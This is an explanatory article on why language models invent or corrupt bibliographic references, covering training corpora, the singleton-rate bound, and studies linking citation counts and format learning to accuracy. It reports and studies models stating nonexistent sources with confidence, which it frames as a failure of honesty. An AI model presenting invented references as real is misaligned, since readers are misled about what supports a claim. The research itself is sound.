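# How citation records in training data affect the honesty of language models about their sources

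## Citation records in training text, and what counts as honest sourcing

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and then produce new text. Much of their training text cites other text, and the models write references too, including some to articles and books that do not exist.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given text from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the token that really came next more probable. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, write the model's probability for a whole text as a product, p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.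 They trained their model on about 1.7 trillion tokens this way. Two shorter stages follow, often called post-training. One uses examples of tasks and good answers, and the other uses people's judgments of which answers are better. The pretraining formula treats citations the same way as ordinary prose. Predicting a page number is handled just like predicting the comma after an author's initial, although a reader needs the page number to find the work and can do without the comma.

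### How citation records reach a corpus

A citation record is a structured description of one work. It lists the authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), year, pages and often a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Records enter a training corpus by several routes, some of which are much better documented than others.

Scholarly papers are the most obvious way for citation records to enter training text, since most of them end in a list of references. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with openly documented training data. Academic PDFs, about 84 million documents, make up 13.6% of its 5.93-trillion-token mix, and papers from the preprint repository arXiv make up another 0.86%. Academic papers made up 3% of YuLan's data. Whether the reference list stays with the paper depends on the pipeline. The PDF filters described in *Olmo 3* cover language, spam, duplicates,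 personal data, tables and numerals, while *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a biomedical pipeline that strips references by pattern matching.

BibTeX records enter training data along with computer code. BibTeX is a plain-text format for storing references, used with the typesetting system TeX. *The Stack* (2022), a collection of source code from GitHub, lists BibTeX's .bib files among the TeX formats it includes, and its version 1.1 contains about 710,000 permissively licensed TeX files. YuLan's developers used data from this collection.

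Publisher pages enter the training data through the web crawl, which makes up 76.1% of Olmo 3's mix. A journal's landing page for an article is an ordinary web page that shows the citation record, often beside a button that exports it as BibTeX. Any count of such pages would be a guess, because Olmo 3's developers sorted their web text by topic, not format.

Library catalogues probably contribute less. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) used the catalogue of HathiTrust, a consortium of libraries, to identify books published before 1929, and then downloaded the books. *Common Corpus* (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly documents, in much the same way. The catalogue entries themselves would enter the training data only if a crawler visited their web pages. Training corpora usually include Wikipedia, but they may not include its footnotes. Olmo 3 and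 the Common Pile both converted its articles to plain text by removing markup, which may have removed the footnotes too. Crawled copies of the same articles would still have them.

A record or fact can therefore appear in the corpus many times, once, or never, and the number of times it appears is its redundancy. In the benchmark from *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the popular medical papers had a median of 3,567 citations and the little-cited ones a median of zero. Each citation is an entry in a reference list that a crawler may or may not have picked up. The singleton rate is the share of training examples made up of facts that appear exactly once. The most redundant material is bibliographic boilerplate, which consists of records and scholarly metadata that recur in near-identical form across many pages. Corpus builders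 remove repeated documents and passages before training, which is called deduplication, but Olmo 3's tool for repeated passages looks for strings of at least 500 bytes, and a single record is usually shorter than that.

### One record in three formats

The table shows how the record of a real paper, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024), might appear in a numbered reference list, in a BibTeX file and on a publisher's page. Bold type marks the parts that differ between papers in the same proceedings volume.

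| Format | Record |
|---|---|
| Reference list | **A. Agrawal, M. Suzgun, L. Mackey, and A. Kalai**, "**Do language models know when they're hallucinating references?**" in *Findings Assoc. Comput. Linguistics: EACL 2024*, 2024, pp. **912–928**. |
| BibTeX | @inproceedings{**agrawal-etal-2024**, author = {**Agrawal, Ayush and Suzgun, Mirac and Mackey, Lester and Kalai, Adam**}, title = {**Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?**}, booktitle = {Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: EACL 2024}, year = {2024}, pages = {**912--928**}, doi = {10.18653/v1/2024.findings-eacl.**62**}} |
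| Publisher's page | Title: **Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?** Authors: **Ayush Agrawal, Mirac Suzgun, Lester Mackey, Adam Kalai**. Volume: Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: EACL 2024. Pages: **912–928**. DOI: 10.18653/v1/2024.findings-eacl.**62** |

Every record in the same style has the same field order and punctuation. Every paper in the volume shares the name of the proceedings and the DOI up to its last two digits. Each of these four authors appears in other records, but the four rarely appear together. A writer who knew only the conventions could get every character outside the bold type right and fill in the rest with something plausible.

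Invented references look much like what such a writer would produce. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venues paired with titles that no index contains, surnames from the right field recombined into new author lists, well-formed DOIs that don't resolve, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Each field looks correct on its own, but no publication matches the combination.

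### Fabricated, corrupted and misattributed

A fabricated reference names a work that does not exist, whether a person or a machine wrote the reference. In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which cited 522 studies, according to *RFK Jr.'s 'MAHA report' revealed to have cited studies that don't exist* (Freedman, 2025). One entry listed an article called "Direct-to-consumer advertising of psychotropic medications for youth: A growing concern", with a real journal, a volume and page numbers. Reporters for NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* could not find the article anywhere. AlterNet's *'Not a real paper': Scientists say MAHA report cites nonexistent sources* reprints the entry from the NOTUS story.

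A corrupted reference points to a real work but has one or more fields wrong. For example, the Agrawal record would be corrupted if it gave the year as 2022 or the pages as 921–982.

Researchers use different rules to distinguish corrupted references from fabricated ones. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, accepted a work as real if both title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual one, and they counted a wrong journal name as an error in a real reference. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check references, uses "hallucinated" for real records in which its builders altered the title, the author list or another field. Rao and Callison-Burch classify each field separately and distinguish a value with no source from one that belongs to a different paper. A "hallucination rate" in one study can therefore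 include references that another study would count as real, so the two rates are not comparable.

Misattribution is citing a real work for a claim that it does not support. Citing Agrawal and colleagues to show that models cannot recall who wrote real papers would be misattribution, because they found that models often can. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into nine categories. Some are simple, as when the source reports side effects in 30% of participants and the citing sentence gives 50%. Others take more understanding to recognize, such as a finding about Twitter stretched to cover all social media. People often make these errors. A review of the medical literature that Liu and colleagues cite put the total rate at 25.4%. For a text with many citations, evaluators measure citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims,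 and citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

### Why references make a good test

A reference is easier to mark right or wrong than most of what a language model writes, because publishers and indexes hold the correct value of nearly every field. As Rao and Callison-Burch put it, a DOI either resolves to the correct paper or it does not. Agrawal and colleagues call references the "model organism" of research on hallucination (false output that reads like fact), as fruit flies are for genetics, because false references are frequent and easy to recognize.

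Looking up references can also produce errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language-model research were phantoms. Rereading the references from the papers' source files lowered that share to about 0.14%. The first figure came from how the software had extracted and classified the references. A work can also have more than one correct record. Of the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 134 had both a preprint and a published version.

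Misattribution is harder to check because somebody has to read the source. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled the same citations, and their agreement was 0.76 on one small sample and 0.63 on another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Figures for how many references exist are therefore generally more reliable than figures for how many support the claims they are cited for.

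### When a false reference is a matter of honesty

A reference indicates that a work exists and, by convention, that the writer consulted it and found support there for the claim. No field of the record states the second part, but it is why readers trust a claim with a reference more than one without. People break this convention too. *GhostCite* (2026) cites an estimate from long before chatbots that writers copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without looking at the original.

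A wrong page number in a citation of a real work is a failure of accuracy. An invented citation is also a failure of honesty, because it implies that its producer consulted a source when it did not. Honesty here means that what a text implies matches the information its producer has, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. One of the papers that ChatGPT wrote for Walters and Wilder included the remark "These are sample bibliography entries and are not meant to represent actual sources." Without that remark, a list of invented works would be a false claim about sources.

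"Consulted" could mean different things for a model, depending on where the reference comes from. An external citation points to a document that the system retrieved when the user asked the question, so the system has consulted the work in a fairly plain sense. An internal citation points to a document the model was trained on. It comes from parametric memory, meaning what the model can produce from its weights alone, without a search or a supplied document. (Some researchers attach an identifier, such as a title or code, to each training document so that the model can cite it.) Here the nearest thing to consultation is that training left the model with information about the work. Agrawal and colleagues propose roughly this standard when they say that a model citing a reference should have enough information about the reference's authors and content.

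A model that falls short of the standard can abstain, either by declining to give a reference or by saying that it knows of none, or it can give the reference and state how sure it is. Its sourcing is calibrated if its confidence in a citation matches how often such citations exist and support the claim. Suppose a model gives 100 references, each at 80% confidence, and only 50 exist. The model is overconfident by at least 30 percentage points. If only 40 of those 50 support their claims, calibrated confidence would have been 40%. Calibration alone does not make the list useful, because a reader who sees 40% on every entry still has to look up all 100.

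### The first measurements, and three explanations

Later work most often starts from the rates of invented and incorrect references reported by Walters, a librarian, and Wilder, a sociologist. In the first week of April 2023, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, each write 42 short literature reviews on subjects typical of first-year university courses, asking for at least five scholarly sources in each. They searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and elsewhere, and browsed the relevant journal issue before declaring an article invented. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 references and 18% of GPT-4's 414 were to works that do not exist. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, most often in dates, volumes and page numbers. Together, these rates imply that about 26% of GPT-3.5's references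 and 62% of GPT-4's were to real works and had no substantive errors.

The details fit the table's division between bold and plain type. Even when a cited work did not exist, the parts of its record that recur across thousands of others were mostly right. Every reference followed American Psychological Association style, and real and invented entries had the same kinds of minor formatting errors. Only 2% of the invented articles appeared in invented journals.

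GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but later audits still find fabricated references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports an overall fabrication rate of 55.4%, with rates for individual models ranging from 10.2% to 98.4%.

Researchers have offered three compatible explanations. Most records may appear too few times in the training text for a model to learn them. This view draws on the finding, cited by Rao and Callison-Burch, that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. A model may also learn the format, which recurs in every record, far better than the content, so that it can always complete a reference whether or not it has learned the work. *GhostCite* makes this point about the rigid templates of academic citation. Finally, the cause may be training that rewards an answer over an admission of ignorance,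 as Walters and Wilder suggested when they observed that people prefer confident replies and that developers train chatbots on people's preferences.

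## The view that rarely repeated records cause invented references

Each time a citation record appears in pretraining, the model becomes slightly more likely to reproduce it. After thousands of appearances, the model almost always reproduces a famous paper's title, authors and journal together. After a single appearance, the effect may be too small to survive the rest of training. On this view, a model recalls the records that its corpus repeats and guesses at those that are rare or absent, which produces invented references in the right format.

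Research on other kinds of text supports the premise. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that larger models memorize more of their training text, and that models memorize more of a text when the corpus contains more copies of it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on factual questions rises with the number of relevant pretraining documents. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *Dreaming Up Authors* as reasons to expect the same of scholarly papers.

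The view also accounts for some patterns in what models cite. *GhostCite* repeated the same requests and found that real citations recurred across runs more than invented ones did, with mean stability scores of up to 0.58 and 0.23 respectively. This fits the view, because a model should reproduce a memorised reference more consistently than a guessed one. The citations that recurred most were to well-known papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a network for analysing images. The share of invented references also rose with the year given in the reference, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. The view can explain this rise because new papers have had little time to gather citations, but any explanation would predict errors for the newest papers, which postdate the models' training data.

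### Reducing invention to the question "is this output valid?"

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) turned the intuition into a theorem, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions and answers. The theorems concern base models, which have only been pretrained. They assume the training text contains no false statements and show that the model will still produce some.

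In the extended version, Kalai and colleagues relate a model's rate of false output to its score on a yes-or-no test they call Is-It-Valid. They reason that a model that wrote only true statements would have to distinguish them from the false ones it could have written.

Plausible texts divide into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of those sets. Training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors no weight, so p(V) = 1. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that a text it writes is an error. Half the items in the test come from p and half come from E, with every error equally likely. The model counts as answering "valid" for a text x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Its share of wrong answers is err_iiv. Then:

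err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and a paper's author list has far more wrong versions. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between how often the model's output falls in A and how often training text does.

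The inequality follows from splitting 2·err_iiv into two parts. Because the test is half valid text and half errors, 2·err_iiv is the probability that training text falls outside A, plus the fraction of E that lies inside A. The first part is at most the probability that the model generates text outside A, plus δ. That text is either valid or an error, and each valid text outside A has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together contribute at most |V|/|E|. The second part is at most the probability that the model generates an error inside A, because each such error has a probability above 1/|E|. Adding the two parts gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the inequality rearranged.

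Suppose a model gets 20% of the test wrong, with |V|/|E| = 0.001 and δ = 0.02. Then at least 37.9% of its output must be false. If it could not tell real records from invented ones at all, err_iiv would be near one half, and nearly everything it wrote about these records would be false.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the training loss when one scales all the probabilities in A up or down together, so a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling them. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ and predicts text badly. Calibration here applies to the probabilities that a model assigns to texts. It is a much weaker condition than calibrated sourcing, and a model can meet it while stating invented references without sign of doubt.

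### The singleton bound

Valid and invalid answers are hardest to tell apart when no pattern connects one fact to another. Kalai and colleagues model such facts as questions, each with one correct answer drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the others. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help a model predict the next person's. The model can do no better than guess on questions its training data never answered.

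The data give a rough indication of how many such questions there are. Alan Turing's estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a birdwatcher has seen many of the species on their list only once, there are probably many species still to see. The singleton rate applies this estimator to training data. It is sr = |S|/N, where S is the set of questions that are answered exactly once in the data and N is the number of training examples.

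A corpus might contain 1,000 citation occurrences, with 300 works cited once and 100 works cited seven times each. The singleton rate is 300/1,000, or 30%, because N counts every citation occurrence rather than the 400 distinct works. In its simple form, the bound implies that a base model will get at least about 30% of such references wrong.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

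err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and the minimum is over all questions. With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the right-hand side is negative and the bound is empty. With a billion occurrences and the same 30% rate, that term is about 0.005, and the bound is about 29.5%, less δ and a negligible amount for the wrong answers. The small example shows how to calculate the rate, but the result has force only for large corpora.

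The theorem also doesn't show that models forget what they saw once, because the singletons only estimate how much the corpus left out, and the forced errors fall on the missing items. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient, calibrated algorithm can keep its errors to about the singleton rate, which a learner would achieve by remembering every answer it had seen and guessing the rest. Explaining why a model gets a record wrong after seeing it once requires a further premise, such as limited memory.

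Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on records that look somewhat like citations. Each record listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, separated by commas. Miao and Kearns varied how often records repeated, trained bigram models on 10,000 records at a time, and had each model generate 10,000 more. As the share of training records seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the share of false records could stay below the share of once-seen ones. A bigram model chooses each field based only on the one before it. After the genre "Drama", it picks a year without any information about which film it is describing, so it easily combines two real records into a false one.

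Large language models use far more context than that. But Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned some on short biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They controlled the amount of repetition in both experiments, so the results are evidence of cause and effect, though for films and biographies rather than references.

### Whether references are patternless facts

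Kalai and Vempala did not think their own bound explained invented references. They reasoned that there are far fewer articles than training documents, and that people publish articles to advertise them. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, so few references would be singletons and the bound would be close to zero. They suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model's weights have to store much more than article titles.

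Citation data give some support to their argument. In a random sample of 100,000 papers, Zhong and colleagues found that 20.9% had no citations and 7.8% had exactly one. The relevant figure for singletons is their share of all citations, which is less than 0.4% because the papers had over two million citations between them.

That figure applies only to a corpus containing every citation, and real corpora contain only some of them. If a corpus kept a random tenth of the citations, the singleton rate for the same papers would be roughly 5%. If it kept a hundredth, the rate would be nearly 40%, because many papers with around a hundred citations would have only one left in the corpus. So the bound for references could be trivial or severe, depending on how much of the scholarly literature a corpus covers. These rough estimates also leave out the copies that CVs and index pages would add.

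The theorem also treats all possible answers as equally likely, whereas references follow patterns. A title about coral reefs, for example, makes some journals and surnames much more likely than others. Such patterns help a model write a believable record but don't help it find out whether the work exists. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied domains where patterns do help a model give correct answers. They trained models on chemical formulas and on changes to DNA sequences, and found that more once-seen examples led to more correct new answers. Chemistry limits which formulas are possible, but no similar limit makes a plausible combination of authors, title and journal likely to have been published. The theorem's pessimistic assumption is therefore probably close to the truth for invented references.

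### Citation counts and accuracy in GPT-4.1

Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers usually use a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its record is repeated in that data. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up all 100 records in Google Scholar. The prompt required a fixed format with no commentary but let the model leave a field blank if unsure. The word "recent" steers the model away from older and better-known works.

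A longer analysis of the same records, by Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives the breakdown. Fifteen records were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had something wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. For the real papers, Niimi used a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning to compare each generated record with the true one. The correlation between this fidelity score and the logarithm of the citation count was r = 0.75, so citations accounted for 56% of the variation. A fitted curve had its inflection near 90 citations, and records seemed to become almost verbatim at around 1,200. (The first paper rounds these to 100 and 1,000.)

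The correlation is strong (r = 0.75), but it leaves out the invented references because they have no true record to compare with. It therefore covers only how badly GPT-4.1 corrupts the records of real papers, and doesn't show whether rarely repeated records cause the model to invent references.

Niimi did compare all 100 records, scoring each 2, 1 or 0 and splitting them at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. But if Niimi recorded the 17 invented works as having zero citations, they all fell into the less-cited group and lowered its average, since each scored 0. The averages imply 49 records in the more-cited group and 51 in the less-cited group. Without the 17, the less-cited group would average about 1.09, which removes about 70% of the difference.

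GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to name. Half of its records had at least 818 citations. In the collection of 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues assembled, the median is 7, and fewer than 0.5% have more than 512. A model that chooses freely mostly names papers it can recall, so the resulting sample contains few of the obscure works that the redundancy view is mainly about.

Neither threshold is a firm cutoff. The 90-citation inflection is where fidelity is halfway between the worst and best real records in the sample, so it does not mark where invention stops. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited record in a cluster of near-perfect ones, and not every record above it was good. Niimi gives the example of a reference that mixed up a paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which had 19,612 citations, with other works with similar titles. Only 15 of the 100 records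 were fully correct, so most of the more-cited half must have contained an error.

The study is also small, covering one model and one discipline. The correlation uses 81 real papers, although 15 and 68 add up to 83. Two records would hardly change the result, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Niimi also collected the citation counts in October 2025, while GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024. For recent papers, many of the counted citations appeared too late for the model to have learned from them.

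### Random samples and counts in open corpora

Zhong and colleagues avoided the selection problem by choosing the papers themselves. They drew 9,108 papers from eight disciplines, taking up to 100 per discipline from each of 13 citation brackets. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for the authors. They calculated the error rate by dividing the number of wrong and missing names by the number of distinct names across the true and generated lists. The rate was above 98% in all three models for papers with at most two citations, but about 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude for papers with more than 4,096. After adjusting for discipline, year, title length and number of authors, they found that each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by 34–36%.

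This is much better evidence than Niimi's that accuracy follows prominence, and it casts doubt on the thresholds. Between 1,025 and 2,048 citations, where Niimi's records were supposedly becoming verbatim, an average of 58% of the names the three models gave were wrong. Models' accuracy evidently differs greatly between papers they volunteer and papers a researcher picks at random, even at the same citation count.

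Two features of the test limit what it shows about invented references. Every title was real, so the models could invent authors but not works. The prompt also gave no way to decline, so a model that couldn't give the right names had to make some up. An assistant that can say "I don't know" might do better, depending on how it was trained and how its answers were graded.

Citation count is only a stand-in for how often a record appears in the corpus. Zhong and colleagues checked it in two ways, first by counting Google results for each title and author list. They discarded the highest fifth of counts in each citation bracket because short titles match unrelated pages. The average stayed at around three results for every bracket up to 128 citations, then climbed to 282 for the most-cited papers. The share of wrong names fell only from 98% to 90% over the brackets where the number of results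 was flat, then to 24% as the number of results rose. This is the pattern one would expect if citations mattered only as a sign of repetition on the web.

For the second check, Zhong and colleagues searched two open corpora, RedPajama and the one used to train the OLMo 2 models, for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. In the OLMo 2 corpus, the average number of matches rose from 0.02 in the lowest citation bracket to 661 in the highest. The median was zero in every bracket except the highest, where it was 4.5. The search probably missed many papers because it needs an exact match, and capitalizing the titles differently cut the highest bracket's average from 661 to 18. If the zeros were accurate, most papers with 3,000 citations would be missing from the corpus. Zhong and colleagues call the counts unreliable and did not test whether errors varied with them.

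Zhong and colleagues tested three models whose training data is undisclosed, so they could only infer from a paper's citation count how often its record was repeated in that data. To settle the matter, researchers could count each record in an open corpus, allowing for different formats, and then question a model trained on that corpus. Zhong and colleagues list this test as future work.

*LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) found a much weaker link. It tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024, and the correlation between a model's memory of a paper and the paper's citation count was only 0.15. These papers were new when the models were trained, so most of their citations came later, and the papers probably varied little in how often they appeared in the training data. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a citation count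 as a count of training examples, especially for recent work.

Repetition may also affect retrieval more than storage. When Zhong and colleagues offered GPT-4o four complete author lists per paper, it chose correctly far more often than chance, scoring 79% after correction for guessing, even for papers with at most two citations. It failed almost completely when asked to produce the same papers' authors. The wrong options came from the same discipline, but some of the success may still reflect clues such as which names go with which specialty. In a harder version, the wrong options replaced an author with a real collaborator of the first author, and scores dropped but stayed well above chance. This suggests that a record that appears rarely can leave enough information for a model to recognize it but too little for the model to write it out. That fits limited repetition as a cause of errors,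 but not the simple version of the view, in which the model can only guess.

### The tilt towards famous works

If models mainly recall the records that their training data repeats, the real works they cite should have unusually high citation counts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports this pattern for ten models. The median citation count of the real works they cited ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with medians of 50 to 100 in the four fields concerned. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that generated reference lists similarly favor highly cited works, as well as prestigious venues and shorter titles.

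Comparing with the median paper somewhat exaggerates the models' tilt towards famous works, since human authors favour them too. A paper with 1,000 citations appears in 100 times as many reference lists as a paper with ten. In the random sample of 100,000 papers from Zhong and colleagues, the typical paper has fewer than ten citations, but about half of all citations go to papers with roughly 100 or more. The models' medians are well above 100. The comparison is rough because fields differ, but the models seem to add to a bias that scholars already have.

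Repetition may not be the only reason. A famous paper may also be the most relevant one to cite, and *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) notes that correlational studies cannot separate a paper's authority from its content. However, between 77.3% and 91.8% of the real works in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* were open access, compared with 50–55% of the literature in general. This suggests that exposure matters, because web crawlers can collect the full text of open-access papers but may collect only the landing page of a paywalled one.

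The tilt toward famous works complicates comparisons between models. Of the ten models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cited the least famous works and had the two highest rates of invented references. A model can lower its rate by naming only works that everyone in the field knows. This matters little to a student who needs one standard reference, but a researcher looking for a neglected study gets either a famous substitute or, when the model names an obscure work, a reference that is more likely to be false.

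## The view that the repeated format teaches models to write references they do not know

Citation records repeat their format far more often than their content. In a corpus with ten million reference-list entries, a paper cited twice gives a model two chances to learn its page numbers, but nearly all ten million entries show that a page range comes near the end and is two numbers joined by a dash. Between these extremes, a journal name may recur thousands of times and a pair of co-authors a few dozen times. Learning the format improves a model's predictions on every record, while learning one paper's page numbers helps only where that paper appears. On this view, a model learns to write a well-formed reference long before it learns most of the works, and it can then complete a reference on any topic even if it knows no paper about it.

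### Learning the pattern before the facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this order of learning in a small model. They invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer, and trained the model on short biographies built from interchangeable sentences. They tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating text.

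Early in training, the model learned how common each value was across the population, such as which cities were frequent birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible using only those frequencies, without knowledge of any individual. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model started to connect names with the right attributes only after the plateau.

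A citation record also has fixed slots filled with values specific to one work, so models probably learn records in the same order. The experiment included no references, however. During the flat stretch, the model spread its probabilities for an unfamiliar person over many cities, matching the population frequencies. It became overconfident about people it had never encountered only when it began to learn facts about individuals in its training data. This complicates the argument, because a model that knew only the pattern made suitably uncertain guesses. A finished reference would not show that uncertainty, though, because the model has to write one value in each slot, and a guessed value looks the same as a remembered one.

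### One invented reference, token by token

In an example from marketing, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. He told the model to give the author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages in that order. The model returned a reference to a paper that does not exist. Niimi found real works that resemble several parts of the reference.

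| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest real work |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., & Sikora, J. | A 2007 paper on product preferences by Ravindra Chitturi, Rajagopal Raghunathan and Vijay Mahajan |
| Year | 2010 | None identified |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
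| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | The journal is real, and published an article by Webber in 2013 |
| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None identified |

The requested style puts the author first, so the model has to begin with a surname, and the topic makes surnames from marketing research more likely. Once the model has written "Chitturi", it predicts every later token with that name in the context. "Raghunathan" becomes much more likely than it would be after another surname, because the two names appear together in the record of the 2007 paper. The initials are already wrong, since both men's first names begin with R. The third author should be Mahajan, but the model wrote "Sciandra", and from there the list matches no paper that Niimi identified.

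The next items in the pattern are a year and a title. "RFM" comes from the question, and the first four words of the title match the paper by Fader and colleagues. Where the real title has the specific phrase "iso-value curves", the model wrote a phrase that would suit hundreds of marketing papers.

The numbers at the end are plausible too. Webber's article appeared in volume 14 in 2013, so volume 12 is about right for 2010. Webber's article was in the fourth issue and started on page 291, which suggests that the journal numbers its pages continuously through each volume. An article on pages 1–10 would then belong in the first issue, where the model put it. Each token only has to be probable after the ones before it, and this process never checks the record against a list of real works.

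Much of this account is inference. GPT-4.1 certainly writes one token at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, but Niimi inferred the sources of the fragments from the finished text. That inference is fairly strong for the pair of surnames and the start of the title, which would otherwise be odd coincidences, and weaker for the journal, which the topic alone might suggest. The claims about which words made others more likely are also inferences, and confirming them would require the model's token probabilities.

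### Numbers that fit each other but not the paper

Niimi's main experiment, with 100 computer-science references, contains a clearer sign that models learn relations between fields as part of the format. His prompt included a sample record dated 2023. He prints five references in which GPT-4.1 made mistakes about real papers, and four of them have the year 2023, although those papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

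In at least two of the four, the wrong volume number matches the wrong year. A paper by Goodfellow and colleagues appeared in volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 gave the right journal but volume 66, which is the volume for 2023. The other paper appeared in a different journal, but GPT-4.1 placed it in volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings. The 2020 proceedings are volume 33, so volume 36 is also correct for 2023.

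Niimi does not discuss this pattern, and there are only two cases, but they suggest that the model had learned how volume numbers increase over the years and followed that rule rather than whatever it had stored about the particular paper. A reader who checked only whether the year and volume agreed would find nothing wrong.

### Well-formed references when the content runs out

If models learn the form of a reference separately from its content, asking them for works they barely know should make the content less accurate but leave the form intact. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports a test of this kind. Four models answered 144 research questions without web search and gave references for each answer. In one condition, they had to cite works from a stated range of years, typically five, that always ended in 2025. The share of references that the checking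 program could match to a real work fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models still gave almost exactly five references per question, as instructed, and at most 2.6% of the references fell outside the range.

The year is easy to get right because the prompt supplies it, but finding a real paper from that year is much harder. The result shows that models can still write a correctly formatted reference when they don't know a real paper to cite. However, the frequency view predicts the same fall, since recent papers have had less time to accumulate copies in the training data.

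Invented references in published papers show a similar split. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS 2025 papers. Two were mainly unfilled templates, including one whose author was "Firstname Lastname". These look like format without content, although people also leave such stubs in their drafts. Ansari put 66 in a category for complete inventions, which by definition share nothing with a real work, not even the venue. Yet all three examples the paper gives for this category name real journals or conferences.

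Invented references often name real venues, presumably because each venue's name recurs in so many records. Any one edited book appears in few records, so book chapters are a useful comparison. Walters and Wilder found that 57% of the invented chapters from GPT-3.5 and 19% of those from GPT-4 were in books that did not exist either, while only 2% of invented articles were in nonexistent journals. The numbers of chapters are tiny (about 4 of 7 and 3 of 16), but the difference is in the direction the format view predicts.

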